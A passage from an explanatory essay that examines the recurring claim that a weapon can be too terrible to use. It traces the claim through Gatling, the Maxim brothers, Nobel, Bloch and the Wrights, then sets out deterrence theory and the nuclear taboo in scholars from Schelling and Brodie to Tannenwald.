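# The Claim That a Weapon Is Too Terrible to Use

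## What the claim says and four ways it could be true

The claim is that people will stop fighting once a weapon is terrible enough. Inventors, financiers, strategists and company executives have made it since at least the 1860s about the machine gun, dynamite, the aeroplane and the nuclear bomb, and some now make it about artificial intelligence.

That sentence makes several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. "Stop fighting" can mean leaving the weapon in storage, staying out of war altogether, or not building the weapon. People might hold back because they fear being attacked in return (retaliation), because nobody could win the war (futility), or because they find the weapon morally intolerable (revulsion). Or armies might shrink because each soldier can do more (substitution). Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, combined most of these ideas in a letter quoted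 in the Nobel Peace Center's *The Woman Behind the Nobel Peace Prize*. He wrote that once armies could annihilate each other, nations would "recoil with horror and disband their troops".

People who agree that a weapon went unused can disagree completely about which of these ways explains it, and about whether that explanation carries over to AI. The reason matters because it bears on whether the next weapon will also go unused. Applying lessons from one weapon to another is risky in any case. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, a study of how states might prevent computer attacks, calls the comparison with nuclear deterrence misleading, because much hostile behaviour online is closer to crime, which states deter only imperfectly.

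### Using the weapon, going to war, building the weapon

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished restraint in using nuclear weapons from restraint in possessing them. In *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), he credited the campaign against their spread with limiting who makes and deploys them. He credited a separate tradition, which he thought no less valuable, with keeping their owners from firing them.

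His examples also show that a country can refrain from using a weapon without refraining from war. The United States fought a long war of attrition in Korea, and the Soviet Union fought and lost a war in Afghanistan, both without using nuclear weapons. The two countries still built large arsenals. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin 2025) puts their combined Cold War total at more than 30,000 strategic nuclear weapons. The absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 therefore does not by itself show that terrible weapons end war or arms races.

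The three kinds of restraint can work against each other. Schelling describes how, in the 1960s, both the American-led alliance and the Soviet Union spent heavily on conventional forces in Europe, which made it possible to keep a war there non-nuclear. He counts this as arms control that neither side acknowledged, but it was also a large investment in the ability to fight a conventional war. *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* raises the general worry that, other things being equal, the risk of conventional conflict rises as the risk of nuclear conflict falls.

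### Retaliation

Two petrol stations face each other across a road. Either owner could cut the price below cost and take all the customers for an afternoon. Neither does, because the other would match the price by evening and both would lose money.

This is deterrence: preventing an act by making the other side expect costs greater than its gains. The definition in The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* is nearly the same, and it too turns on what the other side believes. Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, describes the calculation. A would-be attacker puts a value on each possible outcome, discounts it by how likely it seems, and compares the total for attacking with the total for holding back. In the simplest version the attacker holds back when

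p × C > B

where p is the chance, as the attacker sees it, that the terrible reply will come, C is what that reply would cost the attacker, and B is the gain from attacking. The derivation is short. Attacking is worth B minus p × C, holding back is worth nothing either way, and the attacker picks the larger.

That version assumes that the attack is sure to succeed and that the attacker loses nothing by holding back. Schaub's fuller account drops both assumptions. If q is the chance of success and R is the value of holding back, the attacker is deterred when q × B − p × C is less than R. R matters most when it is negative. A government convinced that its enemy is about to strike anyway has little to lose by going first, and even the threat of a very frightening reply may not stop it.

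The p in the inequality is credibility, or how strongly the threatened side believes that a threat would be carried out. In *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lectures, Slantchev (2014) explains why credibility is hard to achieve. A threat that works never has to be carried out, but carrying out one that fails also hurts the side that made it. The target knows this and may suspect a bluff. One remedy is for the threatening side to remove its own choice about whether to act. Slantchev gives a civilian example from trade law. Many countries have procedures that automatically impose import tariffs when another country subsidises its exports, so a foreign government has less reason to hope that they will not respond.

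A more terrible weapon raises C, but it can also lower p, since carrying out the threat becomes harder to imagine. Goddard and Larkin complain that recent research on nuclear restraint lumps cost and credibility together when they can move in opposite directions. They cite the political scientist Robert Powell's argument that a threat needs less credibility to deter as the costs of war rise. The inequality implies the same, since p only has to exceed B divided by C. Strategists still disagree about how credible a threat remains when carrying it out would destroy the side that made it.

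The threat of retaliation doesn't help if the country attacked can't carry it out. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958) rejected the common view of the 1950s that peace followed automatically once both sides had the bomb. Deterring an attack, he wrote, means "being able to strike back in spite of it". A journalist had argued that it would be folly for the Soviet Union to attack even if it had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers stood at ten separate points in extremely strong shelters, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving. He argued that the force must also be affordable and safe in peacetime. Somebody must be left to give the order and get it through, and the planes or missiles must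 then reach enemy territory, get past its defences and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated.

A side that can clear all these hurdles has second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing the enemy's full attack. The danger is an enemy with first-strike capability, which Slantchev defines as the ability to launch an attack that eliminates the opponent's means of retaliating. If both sides have terrible weapons and both arsenals are vulnerable, each has a reason to shoot first in a crisis and knows that the other does too. The weapons can then make war more likely, which is the negative R again.

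Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, is the condition in which each of two sides can destroy the other even after being struck first. Going first then gains nothing, so the fear of surprise attack fades. In Slantchev's account, MAD also leaves neither side with a credible threat to start a nuclear war, because starting one would be suicide. He adds that the superpowers reached MAD by building so many warheads, on so many kinds of launcher, that no attack could destroy them all. Restraint in using the weapons therefore depended on a large buildup. Because MAD is a condition, a person can condemn it as a policy without being able to escape it, as *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* points out.

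### Futility

Suppose two neighbours quarrel over a strip of garden, and the legal fees would exceed the value of the land whoever won. If both see this, neither sues, even though neither has threatened the other. In the inequality, B is zero or negative, so p no longer matters.

Futility is close to what strategists call denial. Schaub separates threats of punishment, which make an act more harmful to whoever commits it, from threats of denial, which reduce its benefits. A strong fortress denies the attacker a gain but leaves the defender well off. Futility is broader, since everyone who takes part in the war loses.

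Futility is easy to confuse with retaliation, and the confusion was more understandable before 1945. Slantchev observes that a state once had to overcome its enemy's defences before it could do the enemy serious harm, so the power to punish came with winning. With nuclear weapons, a country whose army has collapsed may still be able to burn the victor's cities, which it could not do with a weapon that only makes attacks hopeless.

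Futility also prevents a fight only if both parties judge their chances correctly. The neighbours will still go to court if each is sure of winning and of recovering the fees from the other. A general who thinks that the enemy's new gun will jam, or that his own men are braver, may likewise not realise that a war is futile until it is too late.

### Revulsion

Most people would not poison a neighbour's noisy dog, even if they wanted the quiet and were certain that nobody would ever know.

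A refusal like this does not result from the inequality. Larkin and Goddard (2025), in *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, describe the contrast in terms of emotions, with shame and guilt on one side and fear and self-preservation on the other. They add that even a leader who feels no shame faces consequences for doing what others regard as illegitimate, so other people's revulsion can enter that leader's calculation as an ordinary disadvantage. An outside observer may be unable to tell whether a ruler is acting on scruples or on fear of outraged allies.

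Revulsion also fits badly with the simple claim because it attaches to kinds of weapon and does not rise smoothly with the harm done. Schelling notes that by the end of the 1950s engineers could make nuclear weapons smaller in yield than the largest conventional explosives, yet the small ones fell under the same taboo as the large ones. People defended this by comparing it to a recovering alcoholic refusing "one little drink", since a line at zero is easy to see and keep, while a line anywhere else invites argument. If Schelling is right, the world is protected from small nuclear weapons partly by the agreement to class them with large ones, and how terrible a weapon is matters less than where people have drawn the line.

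### Substitution

Richard Gatling patented a hand-cranked machine gun in 1862. In a later letter, quoted by HistoryNet, he argued that one man with the gun would do the battle duty of a hundred, so large armies would become largely unnecessary. A combine harvester saves labor in the same way, since one driver can harvest a field that used to need twenty people with scythes, and the other nineteen can stay at home.

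This is the only one of the four ways that doesn't depend on fear or horror. The weapon has to let fewer soldiers do the same work, and its being terrible is a side effect. Governments still go to war and use the weapon, but fewer people are exposed to bullets and camp disease. The weak step is the assumption that the owner of a better machine will want the same output as before. Households that buy a washing machine may wash their clothes more often, and a government whose soldiers can each do the work of a hundred may keep all of its soldiers.

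### When only one side has the weapon

The four ways are hardest to tell apart when both sides have the weapon and neither uses it. The differences become clear when only one side has it.

If fear of retaliation is what prevents use, nothing restrains an owner whose opponent lacks the weapon, because the probability of retaliation (p) is zero. Slantchev describes the years before the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 this way. The United States lacked the conventional forces to stop a Soviet invasion of Europe, so it relied on the nuclear threat, which was believable because the Soviet Union had no way to punish it in return. Goddard and Larkin add that the victim may have a nuclear-armed patron, and that the owner may worry that using the weapon now would make it easier for somebody to use one later. Both are still fears of a reply, though a less direct one.

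Owning a few such weapons may not change much, either. In 2014, Slantchev thought that the United States still had a first-strike capability against North Korea, whose arsenal was then very small, and that the logic of MAD therefore did not apply between them.

War also becomes futile only for the side without the weapon, while the side with it has good prospects. Gatling's 1863 sales text relied on this version of the claim, predicting that troops would not fight on such unequal terms. The expected result is a quick surrender, which brings a kind of peace on the owner's terms. If the weaker side misjudges its chances or would rather die than submit, the result is a massacre.

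Substitution makes matters worse for the side without the weapon. The side that has it can fight with fewer of its own people at risk, so a war that would once have meant too many losses may start to look acceptable.

Only revulsion restrains the owner out of concern for the people on the other side. Slantchev reports that some Americans discussed a preventive war while their country was ahead, but the idea never got far, mostly because a democracy finds it extremely difficult to begin a nuclear war in cold blood and kill millions of civilians. This is one scholar's reading, and it doesn't settle how much was conscience and how much was politics. The cases of non-use that Schelling credits to the taboo all involved a possible target without nuclear weapons. Between the United States and the Soviet Union, he thought the main reason was the prospect of retaliation.

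## The case made for machine guns, dynamite and aircraft before 1918

Most of the people who claimed before 1918 that a weapon was too terrible to use also made or sold that weapon. This is a reason to check their arguments closely, but it doesn't refute them, and some of the original arguments are better than the versions people now quote.

### Gatling's two arguments

Gatling's 1877 letter is mostly about illness. In 1861 he had watched troops leave Indianapolis for the front and the wounded, sick and dead come home. He wrote that most of the dead had lost their lives "not in battle, but by sickness and exposure". He argued that a gun letting one man do the battle duty of a hundred would keep the others out of the army camps.

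He was right that disease killed more soldiers than battle did. The Warsaw banker Ivan Bloch, in *The Future of War in Its Technical Economic and Political Relations*, reckoned that disease usually killed two or three soldiers for every one who died of wounds, and ten for every one in Spain's war in Cuba. If an army of 10,000 loses 300 men to disease and 100 to the enemy, 400 die. If 100 gunners could do the same fighting, about three would die of disease at the same rate. Even if the enemy killed all the others, the total would be 100. This holds only if the government sends the other 9,900 men home.

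The line in the 1863 sales text that men will not fight "when there is no chance of victory" was a different promise, made to buyers in the middle of a war.

Writers often confuse the argument that a terrible weapon will discourage war with the argument that a weapon can reduce the number of soldiers needed. American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun* places Gatling among inventors who hoped to discourage war "by making warfare ever more terrible", and then quotes his 1877 letter as proof. But in that passage Gatling wrote about needing fewer soldiers and didn't mention terror.

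The 1863 promise also holds only while the buyer's enemy has no Gatlings, and Gatling spent the following decades selling them to almost anyone. HistoryNet lists both Russia and Turkey among his customers, and both China and Japan. Historians disagree about whether he would have armed both sides in the American Civil War. HistoryNet reports that he opposed slavery and offered the gun only to the Union, while American Heritage reports that he was willing to sell to the Confederacy too.

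In 1877, the year of the letter and of a great railway strike in the United States, Gatling's company offered guns to a railway for use against rioters. Three Gatlings had already guarded the New York Times building during the 1863 riots against conscription. As in the letter, the gun takes the place of soldiers, since a few men with one can hold a street that would otherwise need a company of infantry. It does this well against rioters, but that has nothing to do with ending war.

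Gatling wrote the letter fifteen years after his patent, when he had a business to defend, so it is weak evidence of what he was thinking in 1861. The company's sales methods could be brutal. American Heritage cites a Marine Corps historian, George Chinn, for the story that its demonstrators abroad sometimes set up their guns against a prospective customer's enemy and repelled a charge. But HistoryNet reports that late in life Gatling sometimes regretted the invention after seeing that it had not deterred war, which suggests he had at some point believed it might.

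### The Maxim brothers

Gatling gunners had to turn a crank to fire. Hiram Maxim, an American inventor working in England, built a gun that used its own recoil to reload and fire. His first working model, in 1884, fired 666 rounds in under a minute, according to LaFrance (2016), in *People Thought Machine Guns Might Prevent Wars*. She quotes the New York Times, which wrote in 1897 that the devastating effects of such guns had made rulers "give greater thought to the outcome of war" before entering one, and called the guns "peace-producing and peace-retaining terrors".

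This claim about how carefully governments think is reasonable up to a point, since a ruler who expects worse losses has more reason to consider whether a war is worth fighting. But careful thought leads to peace only if the ruler decides against war, and one who has the guns when his neighbour doesn't may still decide to attack.

Hiram Maxim himself made a more modest claim. The newspaper columnist Civis, in *Inviting a Review*, recalled after Maxim's death that the inventor had said his gun would tend to shorten wars. That is a weaker claim than saying it would prevent them, and the gun could shorten a war by killing people faster. Civis also repeated a joke that somebody had once made to King Edward, that Maxim had prevented more men from dying of old age than any other man living.

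Maxim was frank about money. In his memoir, quoted in The National Interest's *Maxim’s Machine Gun Slaughtered Hundreds of Thousands of People*, he recalled meeting an American in Vienna in 1882 who told him to give up chemistry and electricity and get rich by helping Europeans "cut each others' throats with greater facility". He later designed an inhaler for bronchitis, and LaFrance quotes his complaint that he got credit for inventing a killing machine but came close to disgrace for inventing something to relieve suffering.

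The fullest defence of the machine gun as a humane weapon came from Hudson Maxim, an inventor of explosives and Hiram Maxim's younger brother. In *Defenseless America* (1915), he called the quick-firing gun "the greatest life-saving instrument ever invented", and he meant this literally. He compared it to the giant dredges at the Panama Canal, each of which did the pick-and-shovel work of a thousand men. An automatic gun, he argued, likewise let one man do the work of a hundred, so the hundred could stay at home. Gatling had made the same argument in his letter about his own, less advanced gun.

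Hudson Maxim also argued that modern guns saved lives by forcing armies to spread out and fight from far away. In ancient battles, he said, men packed together and fought with swords, and half of them might die. He estimated that if the European armies then at war, some seventeen million men, had fought by hand, a third of them would have died, at least ten times the proportion that actually had. This comparison is too favorable to guns. Even a small proportion of seventeen million is a great many people, and the armies of 1915 had been fighting for months and were nowhere near finished, while ancient armies could bring only so many men to one field and usually settled the matter there.

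His last argument was about cost and used figures from two opponents of war. Bloch had put the economic value of an average soldier at about $1,000. The American peace campaigner David Starr Jordan had estimated that it cost about $15,000 to kill one. An army that killed a thousand of the enemy therefore spent $15 million to destroy $1 million worth of men. Expensive weapons ought to make governments hesitate, he argued, so people who wanted peace should support them. The obvious reply in 1915 was that Europe had bought the expensive weapons and gone to war anyway. He answered with a claim nobody could check, that a disarmed Europe would have fought sooner and killed ten times as many people with scythes and carving knives.

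Hudson Maxim thought war inevitable and did not believe that any weapon would end it. He hoped his book would put "a few more men and a few more guns on the firing-line", rather than replace men with guns. He also wanted the United States to hold 500 million pounds of smokeless powder, which was his own trade, instead of its forty to fifty million. Years earlier he had suggested to Canada's representative in London that the Canadians buy some automatic guns. Yet he gave away ten thousand copies of the book and took no royalties on the cheap edition, so he was probably sincere despite his financial interest.

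### Nobel's impossible weapon

Nobel's version of the claim depended on a weapon that did not yet exist. Bertha von Suttner, the Austrian novelist and peace campaigner, recalled in her memoirs that when they met in Paris in 1876, he said he wished he could make a substance or a machine so devastating that war would become impossible. Years later he teased her that his factories might end war sooner than her peace congresses. The remark survives in several wordings, some with "dynamite" instead of "factories", and accounts differ over whether he wrote it or said it. The usual versions share the condition that two army corps must be able to annihilate each other in a second.

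Nobel's condition is much stricter than anything Gatling or the Maxims asked for. The destruction has to be mutual, so the one-sided advantage in Gatling's sales text would not count. It also has to be almost instant, which leaves no time for one army to wear the other down. Dynamite, which engineers mostly used for blasting rock, met neither requirement. A later war fought with dynamite and machine guns is therefore poor evidence against what Nobel said, though it counts against the popular version, in which dynamite itself brings peace.

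Nobel owned explosives factories, so he had an obvious reason to hope that terrible weapons would end war. But in the will he signed in 1895, he also endowed a prize for people who worked to reduce standing armies and promote peace congresses, the meetings he had teased Suttner about.

### Bloch's case that war had become suicide

Ivan Bloch, called Jean in his American edition, was a pedlar in Warsaw before becoming a banker and railway president. He spent eight years studying war as an economic problem and published six volumes on it in Russian. The British journalist W. T. Stead interviewed him for the English abridgement of 1899. Bloch's case was more detailed than Nobel's single sentence and included tables of rifle tests, grain imports and soldiers' rations.

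Stead asked Bloch whether he meant that war was morally impossible. "No such thing," Bloch replied. He left out moral considerations because they could not be measured. By war he meant one between great powers, above all Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy against France and Russia. He set aside colonial campaigns as "trumpery expeditions", which excluded most of the people then facing machine guns. *Science and the Great War*, written during the war of 1914–18, also describes him as thinking solely of struggles between great powers. He accepted that governments could still start such a war, though only "at the price of suicide". By impossible he meant that no great power could win it and keep its society intact.

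His argument begins with how weapons had changed since the Franco-German War of 1870–71. The magazine rifle held several cartridges, so a soldier no longer had to reload after every shot. Its bullet flew nearly level, about five feet above the ground, and endangered everyone along its path, whereas the old bullet had passed high over most of the field before coming down. The new powder gave off almost no smoke, so soldiers who saw their comrades fall could not see who had shot them.

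| Bloch's figures | 1870s | Late 1890s |
|---|---|---|
| Shots a soldier could fire in a minute | – | 12 times as many as in 1870 |
| Cartridges a Russian soldier carried | 84 | 170 |
| Pieces from an ordinary bursting shell | 19 to 30 | 240 |
| Bullets and pieces from a shrapnel shell | 37 | 340 |
| German troops facing France | up to 500,000 | over 1,000,000 |

Bloch multiplied improvements like these together. He calculated that the rifle then in service was five times as deadly as the French rifle of 1870, and that the next one would be forty times as deadly. French artillery as a whole, counting the extra guns, was by his figures 116 times as powerful as in 1870. The Spectator's reviewer repeated the rifle figures in 1899 and saw no reason to doubt them.

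The figures Bloch used describe what a weapon can do under test, and weapons do less in battle. One index rated the French and German rifles of his day at more than four times the German rifle of 1871. But in Chile's then-recent civil war, by his own account, a company with modern rifles put 82 of the enemy out of action and a company with old ones put out 34, a ratio of about 2.4. He admitted that multiplying the losses of 1870 by his artillery figures gave losses too high to be believed, since no army could be large enough to suffer them.

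Another of his calculations has 10,000 men advancing more than a mile under artillery fire. The guns fire 1,450 rounds, which scatter 275,000 bullets and fragments, and 10,330 of these hit somebody. Bloch concluded that every man might be struck. If the hits fell at random, though, some men would receive two or three and others none. The share who escape is

e^(−10,330/10,000) ≈ 0.36

or about 3,600 men. The other 6,400 are dead or wounded before the attack has properly begun, so the correction does little for the general who ordered it.

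A man firing from a trench exposes only his head and hands, about an eighth of his height. Bloch estimated to Stead that 100 men in a trench could put 336 of 400 attackers out of action while they crossed 300 yards, leaving 64 to take the trench from the 100 defenders. He thought an attacker needed about eight men for each defender. He therefore expected everybody to dig, which would make the spade as necessary as the rifle. The armies would face each other across a belt a thousand paces wide that nobody could cross alive.

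Soldiers objected to this, and Bloch printed many of their objections. They said that frightened men shoot badly and that attackers can use woods and folds in the ground. He answered that a man resting his rifle on a trench need not aim, because a level shot endangers everything in front of it for 660 yards. Hudson Maxim later repeated a better objection, Napoleon's principle that a commander needs to be stronger only at the point where he strikes. Two armies of equal size can still meet at eight to one somewhere. Bloch's answer to this principle was that a small company with magazine rifles could hold out until reinforcements came. When he asked the Tsar to have experts examine the book, they found some mistakes but recommended it for all staff officers, though Bloch did not claim that they accepted his conclusion.

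Bloch expected failed attacks to make the war long, with battles that lasted for days and ended with both sides claiming victory. Taking a modern fortress would need about 120 days if all went well, and he cited the German field marshal Helmuth von Moltke's view that a decision would take at least two years. Officers would die first, because they had to move about while their men lay in cover. In the Chilean war 23 per cent of officers died, compared with 13 per cent of the men. Bloch feared that armies made up largely of reservists would turn into mobs without their officers.

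Gatling had expected better guns to shrink armies. Bloch estimated that the two alliances would mobilise about ten million men between them, and that each man would cost about eight shillings a day to maintain in the field. At twenty shillings to the pound, that is £4 million a day, or £1,460 million a year, more than the roughly £1,250 million spent on all the wars in Europe from Waterloo to 1878.

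Stead pointed out that bankrupt countries had often fought and sometimes won. Bloch thought those precedents no longer applied, because modern economies ran on credit. He expected the outbreak of war to cut the price of securities by 25 to 50 per cent, so governments would struggle to borrow. They would print money instead, prices would rise, and the eight shillings would rise to nearly twenty.

Bloch thought the most serious obstacle to war was economic, mainly the supply of food. He compared what each country grew with what it imported, and calculated how many days a year its people would lack bread if imports stopped. Using figures for 1894–95, he got 274 days for Britain, 102 for Germany, 75 for Italy, 36 for France and 7 for Austria, while Russia had a surplus of grain.

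These numbers are calculated as if no food got through and people ate as they do in peacetime, so they overstate how soon anyone would starve. Bloch himself allowed that Britain's fleet might keep some supplies coming. But the numbers are also based on a normal harvest, which makes them too optimistic in that respect. Mobilisation would take at least half of the strong workers from German fields, and the army would take over the railways that brought food to the cities. A French minister, Auguste Burdeau, once appointed a committee to find out how the population would eat during a war, but the military authorities objected and the inquiry stopped.

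Bloch argued that hunger at home would decide the war however the soldiers fought, and might set off revolutions that brought down the winner's government as well as the loser's. He noted that the districts that grew the least food had the most socialists, and asked how long the people of Paris or Berlin would tolerate doubled bread prices while the factories stood idle and the army made no progress.

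This is an argument from futility. Bloch and Stead compared war to a court of appeal that ruins both parties and can no longer give a verdict, so sensible governments would find another court. The argument described a future war very well, and the trenches of 1914–18 bore out much of the military part. It is weakest in the step from "nobody can win" to "nobody will try", which Bloch gave no figures to support. He even supplied evidence against it. He said that nations would very seldom go to war if they counted the cost beforehand. By one estimate that he quoted, the United States could have bought the freedom of its slaves for £160 million, but it fought a civil war that cost £1,000 million instead.

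Bloch acknowledged in his preface that the ruinousness of war was no sufficient guarantee against its breaking out. Stead told him that Rudyard Kipling expected war to end once somebody invented a machine that reliably killed half of the combatants. Bloch agreed, but thought armies would first have to learn the lesson through terrible slaughter. He also said that the next war, if it came, would prove only that war was impossible. His forecast is therefore hard to refute and offers little assurance of peace.

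Bloch also had interests at stake. He had made his fortune in banking and railways, and he estimated that a great war would wreck the market for securities. He also wanted governments to take the £250 million a year they spent preparing for war and use it for schools and for peasants whose poverty he described to Stead at length. He calculated that Russia, his own country, would fare better in a war than any other because it could feed itself. But he insisted that a Russian army crossing the frontier would face the same trenches as any other invader, and that no conquest would be worth the sacrifice.

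### Wright and the end of surprise

Orville Wright had a similar hope for the aeroplane. In a letter of June 1917 he recalled that he and his brother Wilbur, who together made the first powered flights in 1903, had thought their invention would make further wars practically impossible. He was thinking of reconnaissance rather than the bombing of cities. Aircraft would let each side watch the other, so governments would see that they could not win by surprise. No country would then attack another of equal size, because it would know that it could win only by wearing the enemy out.

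On this view the aeroplane need not be terrible, because it lowers the attacker's chance of success and could do so unarmed. But both sides must have aeroplanes and be unwilling to fight a long war of exhaustion. The Wrights had sold aeroplanes to the United States Army well before 1917, so they too had a commercial reason to think well of military flying.

By the time Wright wrote, Europe had been fighting that war of exhaustion for almost three years. He thought aircraft were part of the reason neither side could win, because both had roughly equal numbers of them. He now proposed giving the Allies enough aircraft to drive the German machines back behind their own lines. Germany would then be unable to direct its guns or see the Allied armies move, and the Allies could win and end the war.

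## Three explanations of why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945

The first nuclear weapons, like machine guns and aeroplanes, were used as soon as their owners had a war to fight. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. No country has used one in war since, which few people expected. In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that some of the bombs would go off within ten years. Nina Tannenwald quotes this forecast in *The Nuclear Taboo*, her book about American decisions on the bomb, and adds that countries rarely leave a weapon unused in the next war once it has proved useful.

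Some scholars attribute the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 to fear of retaliation, and others to revulsion at the weapons. A smaller group accepts neither explanation. Some of them think the great powers had already lost interest in fighting each other, and others think the world has been lucky. If the explanation is luck, eighty-one years without a nuclear attack are weak evidence that the next year will pass without one.

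### Fear of retaliation

In *Implications for Military Policy*, an essay in his book *The Absolute Weapon*, the American strategist Bernard Brodie (1946) rejected the idea that the bomb's horror alone would make war impossible. He wrote that modern war was already horrible enough to deter any sensible government, yet it had not done so. He thought people in the 1930s had hated war more deeply than in any earlier period, but war came anyway because a few irresponsible dictators and their general staffs believed that aggression would succeed with little loss. Brodie hoped to destroy the belief that the losses would be small, if not in the mind of a mad ruler then at least among the officers the ruler relied on.

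J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the bomb's design, called it a weapon for aggressors, with surprise and terror built into it. Brodie replied that this was true only if the attacker had no reason to fear retaliation. A government gains little by destroying its enemy's cities a few hours or days before it loses its own. Even the winner would suffer far more physical destruction than Germany had in the war just ended, so no victory would be worth the damage. Retaliation did not have to be certain, as long as the attacker believed there was a good chance of it.

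Brodie concluded that the main job of the armed forces was now to prevent wars, and that the United States had to protect its ability to strike back. He wanted the retaliatory force scattered over many large reservations, with its bombs stored underground and its own communications system. He thought its commander should be free to act once he knew that atomic bombs were hitting the country, since the government's leaders might already be dead. Brodie believed the bomb would encourage aggression if an attacker did not have to fear such a force. One of the worst situations he could imagine was a secret monopoly, in which one country broke an international ban and the others found out too late.

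Brodie thought the atomic bomb would prevent war, though the machine gun had not, mostly because of how quickly it could destroy a city. Ordinary bombers could already do so with explosives and incendiaries, but they needed a long campaign. The atomic bomb could do the same damage in a few days.

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that in a slow war, either side can offer concessions or open talks when its losses become intolerable. A government can therefore start such a war intending to stop if it goes badly. It can't count on having time to stop a nuclear war, because the fighting might escalate to total destruction at any point.

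Jervis also distinguished two meanings of winning. A country might end a war better off than it began, or merely better off than if it had made the concessions needed to avoid fighting. Britain and France did not profit from the Second World War, but they did better than they would have under Nazi rule, so fighting made sense. He thought no country could win an all-out nuclear war in either sense. American officials sometimes missed this. A secret 1972 White House memorandum defined sufficient forces as those that would leave the United States in discernibly better shape than the Soviet Union. Jervis objected that a government should ask whether it would regret the war, and it could deeply regret a war that left it in better shape than its enemy.

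Kenneth Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, added that the result of a nuclear war is easy to foresee. He quoted the sociologist Georg Simmel, who observed that two sides can often learn which is stronger only by fighting. Before a conventional war, each side can persuade itself that it will win, or at least that it will lose slowly and not too badly. In a nuclear world, Waltz wrote, "one is uncertain about surviving or being annihilated". A government can see the danger without a close estimate of the enemy's army, by counting the warheads that might get through and assuming that each will severely damage at least one city.

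Some made-up numbers show why this helps. Suppose a government values a province at 10 and would really lose 12 in a conventional war to take it. If its generals underestimate the losses by a quarter, they will expect to lose 9, and the war will look worthwhile. If the real losses would be 1,000, the generals could underestimate them by nine-tenths and still expect to lose 100 for something worth 10. Ordinary overconfidence could therefore start the first war but would be far too small to start the second. Ivan Bloch needed six volumes of rifle tests and grain tables to argue that a great war would ruin everyone, and the general staffs could dispute his figures. Nuclear weapons make a version of his conclusion obvious without such detailed evidence.

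A better gun also gave its owner an advantage over an enemy with older guns. In 1906 the British battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete because it could outrange them. Waltz pointed out that missiles don't have to fight other missiles. An old missile can still destroy a city if it survives long enough to be fired, and its owner doesn't have to defeat the enemy's army first.

Waltz's example of carelessness was the Crimean War, which Britain and France blundered into in 1854 expecting an easy win, with vague plans and little thought for Russia's situation. He contrasted this with the caution of Kennedy and Khrushchev, the American and Soviet leaders, in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Waltz accepted that if caution comes from the weapons, other countries that acquire them should become more cautious too. He thought the slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world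 safer. He argued that a country that could deter attack would not need extra territory for its security, which would remove a major reason for war. In 1990, in *Nuclear myths and political realities*, he called the weapons "a tremendous force for peace".

Jervis did not go that far. A government that finds its situation intolerable may attack even when its chances are poor, and may convince itself that they are better than they look. He therefore doubted that deeply dissatisfied countries would have relations as stable as those between the Americans and the Soviets, even if both sides could retaliate.

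The clearest evidence against this school would be a nuclear attack on a country that the attacker knew could reply in kind. A large conventional war between two nuclear powers would count against Brodie in particular, because he doubted that fear could be strong enough to keep the bomb out of a war but too weak to prevent the war. Jervis himself listed some awkward cases: Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, though on a small scale, and in 1973 Syria nearly pushed nuclear-armed Israel off the Golan Heights. Fear of retaliation also can't explain why a nuclear power would spare an enemy that could not retaliate.

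### The nuclear taboo

Tannenwald's article *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) starts from the wars in which nuclear powers faced opponents without the bomb. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, nor did Britain in the Falklands or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. The non-nuclear side often wasn't deterred. China attacked American troops in Korea, and Argentina seized the Falklands from Britain. Sweden and Switzerland chose not to build bombs, although they could have and had no American guarantee to protect them.

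Tannenwald argues that nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945 partly because of a nuclear taboo, a norm that using them is unacceptable whatever the military advantage. The taboo is a belief about what countries should do, so non-use alone doesn't prove that it exists. She claims that the overall pattern of restraint makes no sense without the taboo, but not that the taboo explains every case, or even most of the restraint.

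She tests this by reading what American leaders said when they considered using the bomb. If they were weighing only practical consequences, they should have talked about targets, stockpiles and the risk of a wider war. If there was a taboo, some should also have said that using the bomb was wrong in itself, or complained that other people thought so. She also looks at which side had to justify its position. In 1945 the few officials with doubts about bombing Japan had to make the case against it. Most others had long assumed that the United States would use the bomb once it was ready.

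Five years later the burden had begun to shift. When Chinese troops entered the Korean War in late 1950 and threatened the American-led forces with disaster, the heads of the American armed services gave practical reasons for not using the bomb. They had few bombs to spare from the defence of Europe, they saw few good targets, and an indecisive attack would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. But a State Department officer warned that the world would react much more strongly to an atomic attack than to a conventional one with the same results. He wrote that people saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning".

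President Truman seems to have shared some of this feeling. Dean Rusk, then a senior diplomat, recalled that the air force had dropped the largest conventional bomb in the American arsenal on a dam on the Yalu River and only scarred it. The head of the air force reported that destroying the dam would take a nuclear weapon, and Truman refused to use one.

Tannenwald's best evidence comes from President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, who both wanted to get rid of the taboo. By the time Eisenhower took office in 1953, the United States had many more bombs, including small ones meant for the battlefield. He thought of them as ordinary weapons, and cheaper ones. At a secret meeting that March, he and Dulles agreed that somehow the "tabu" around atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed". Dulles admitted that, given world opinion, "we could not use an A-bomb". They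 had no reason to invent a moral obstacle, since they were talking to their own advisers and wanted it gone.

This is good evidence that they felt constrained, but weaker evidence that the constraint would have held. In May 1953 Eisenhower's National Security Council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the peace talks broke down. A few weeks later the Chinese agreed to acceptable terms. Tannenwald concedes that the United States never carried out the plan partly because of fortunate timing. She thinks the taboo prevented a casual decision to use the bomb earlier and so left time for the war to end.

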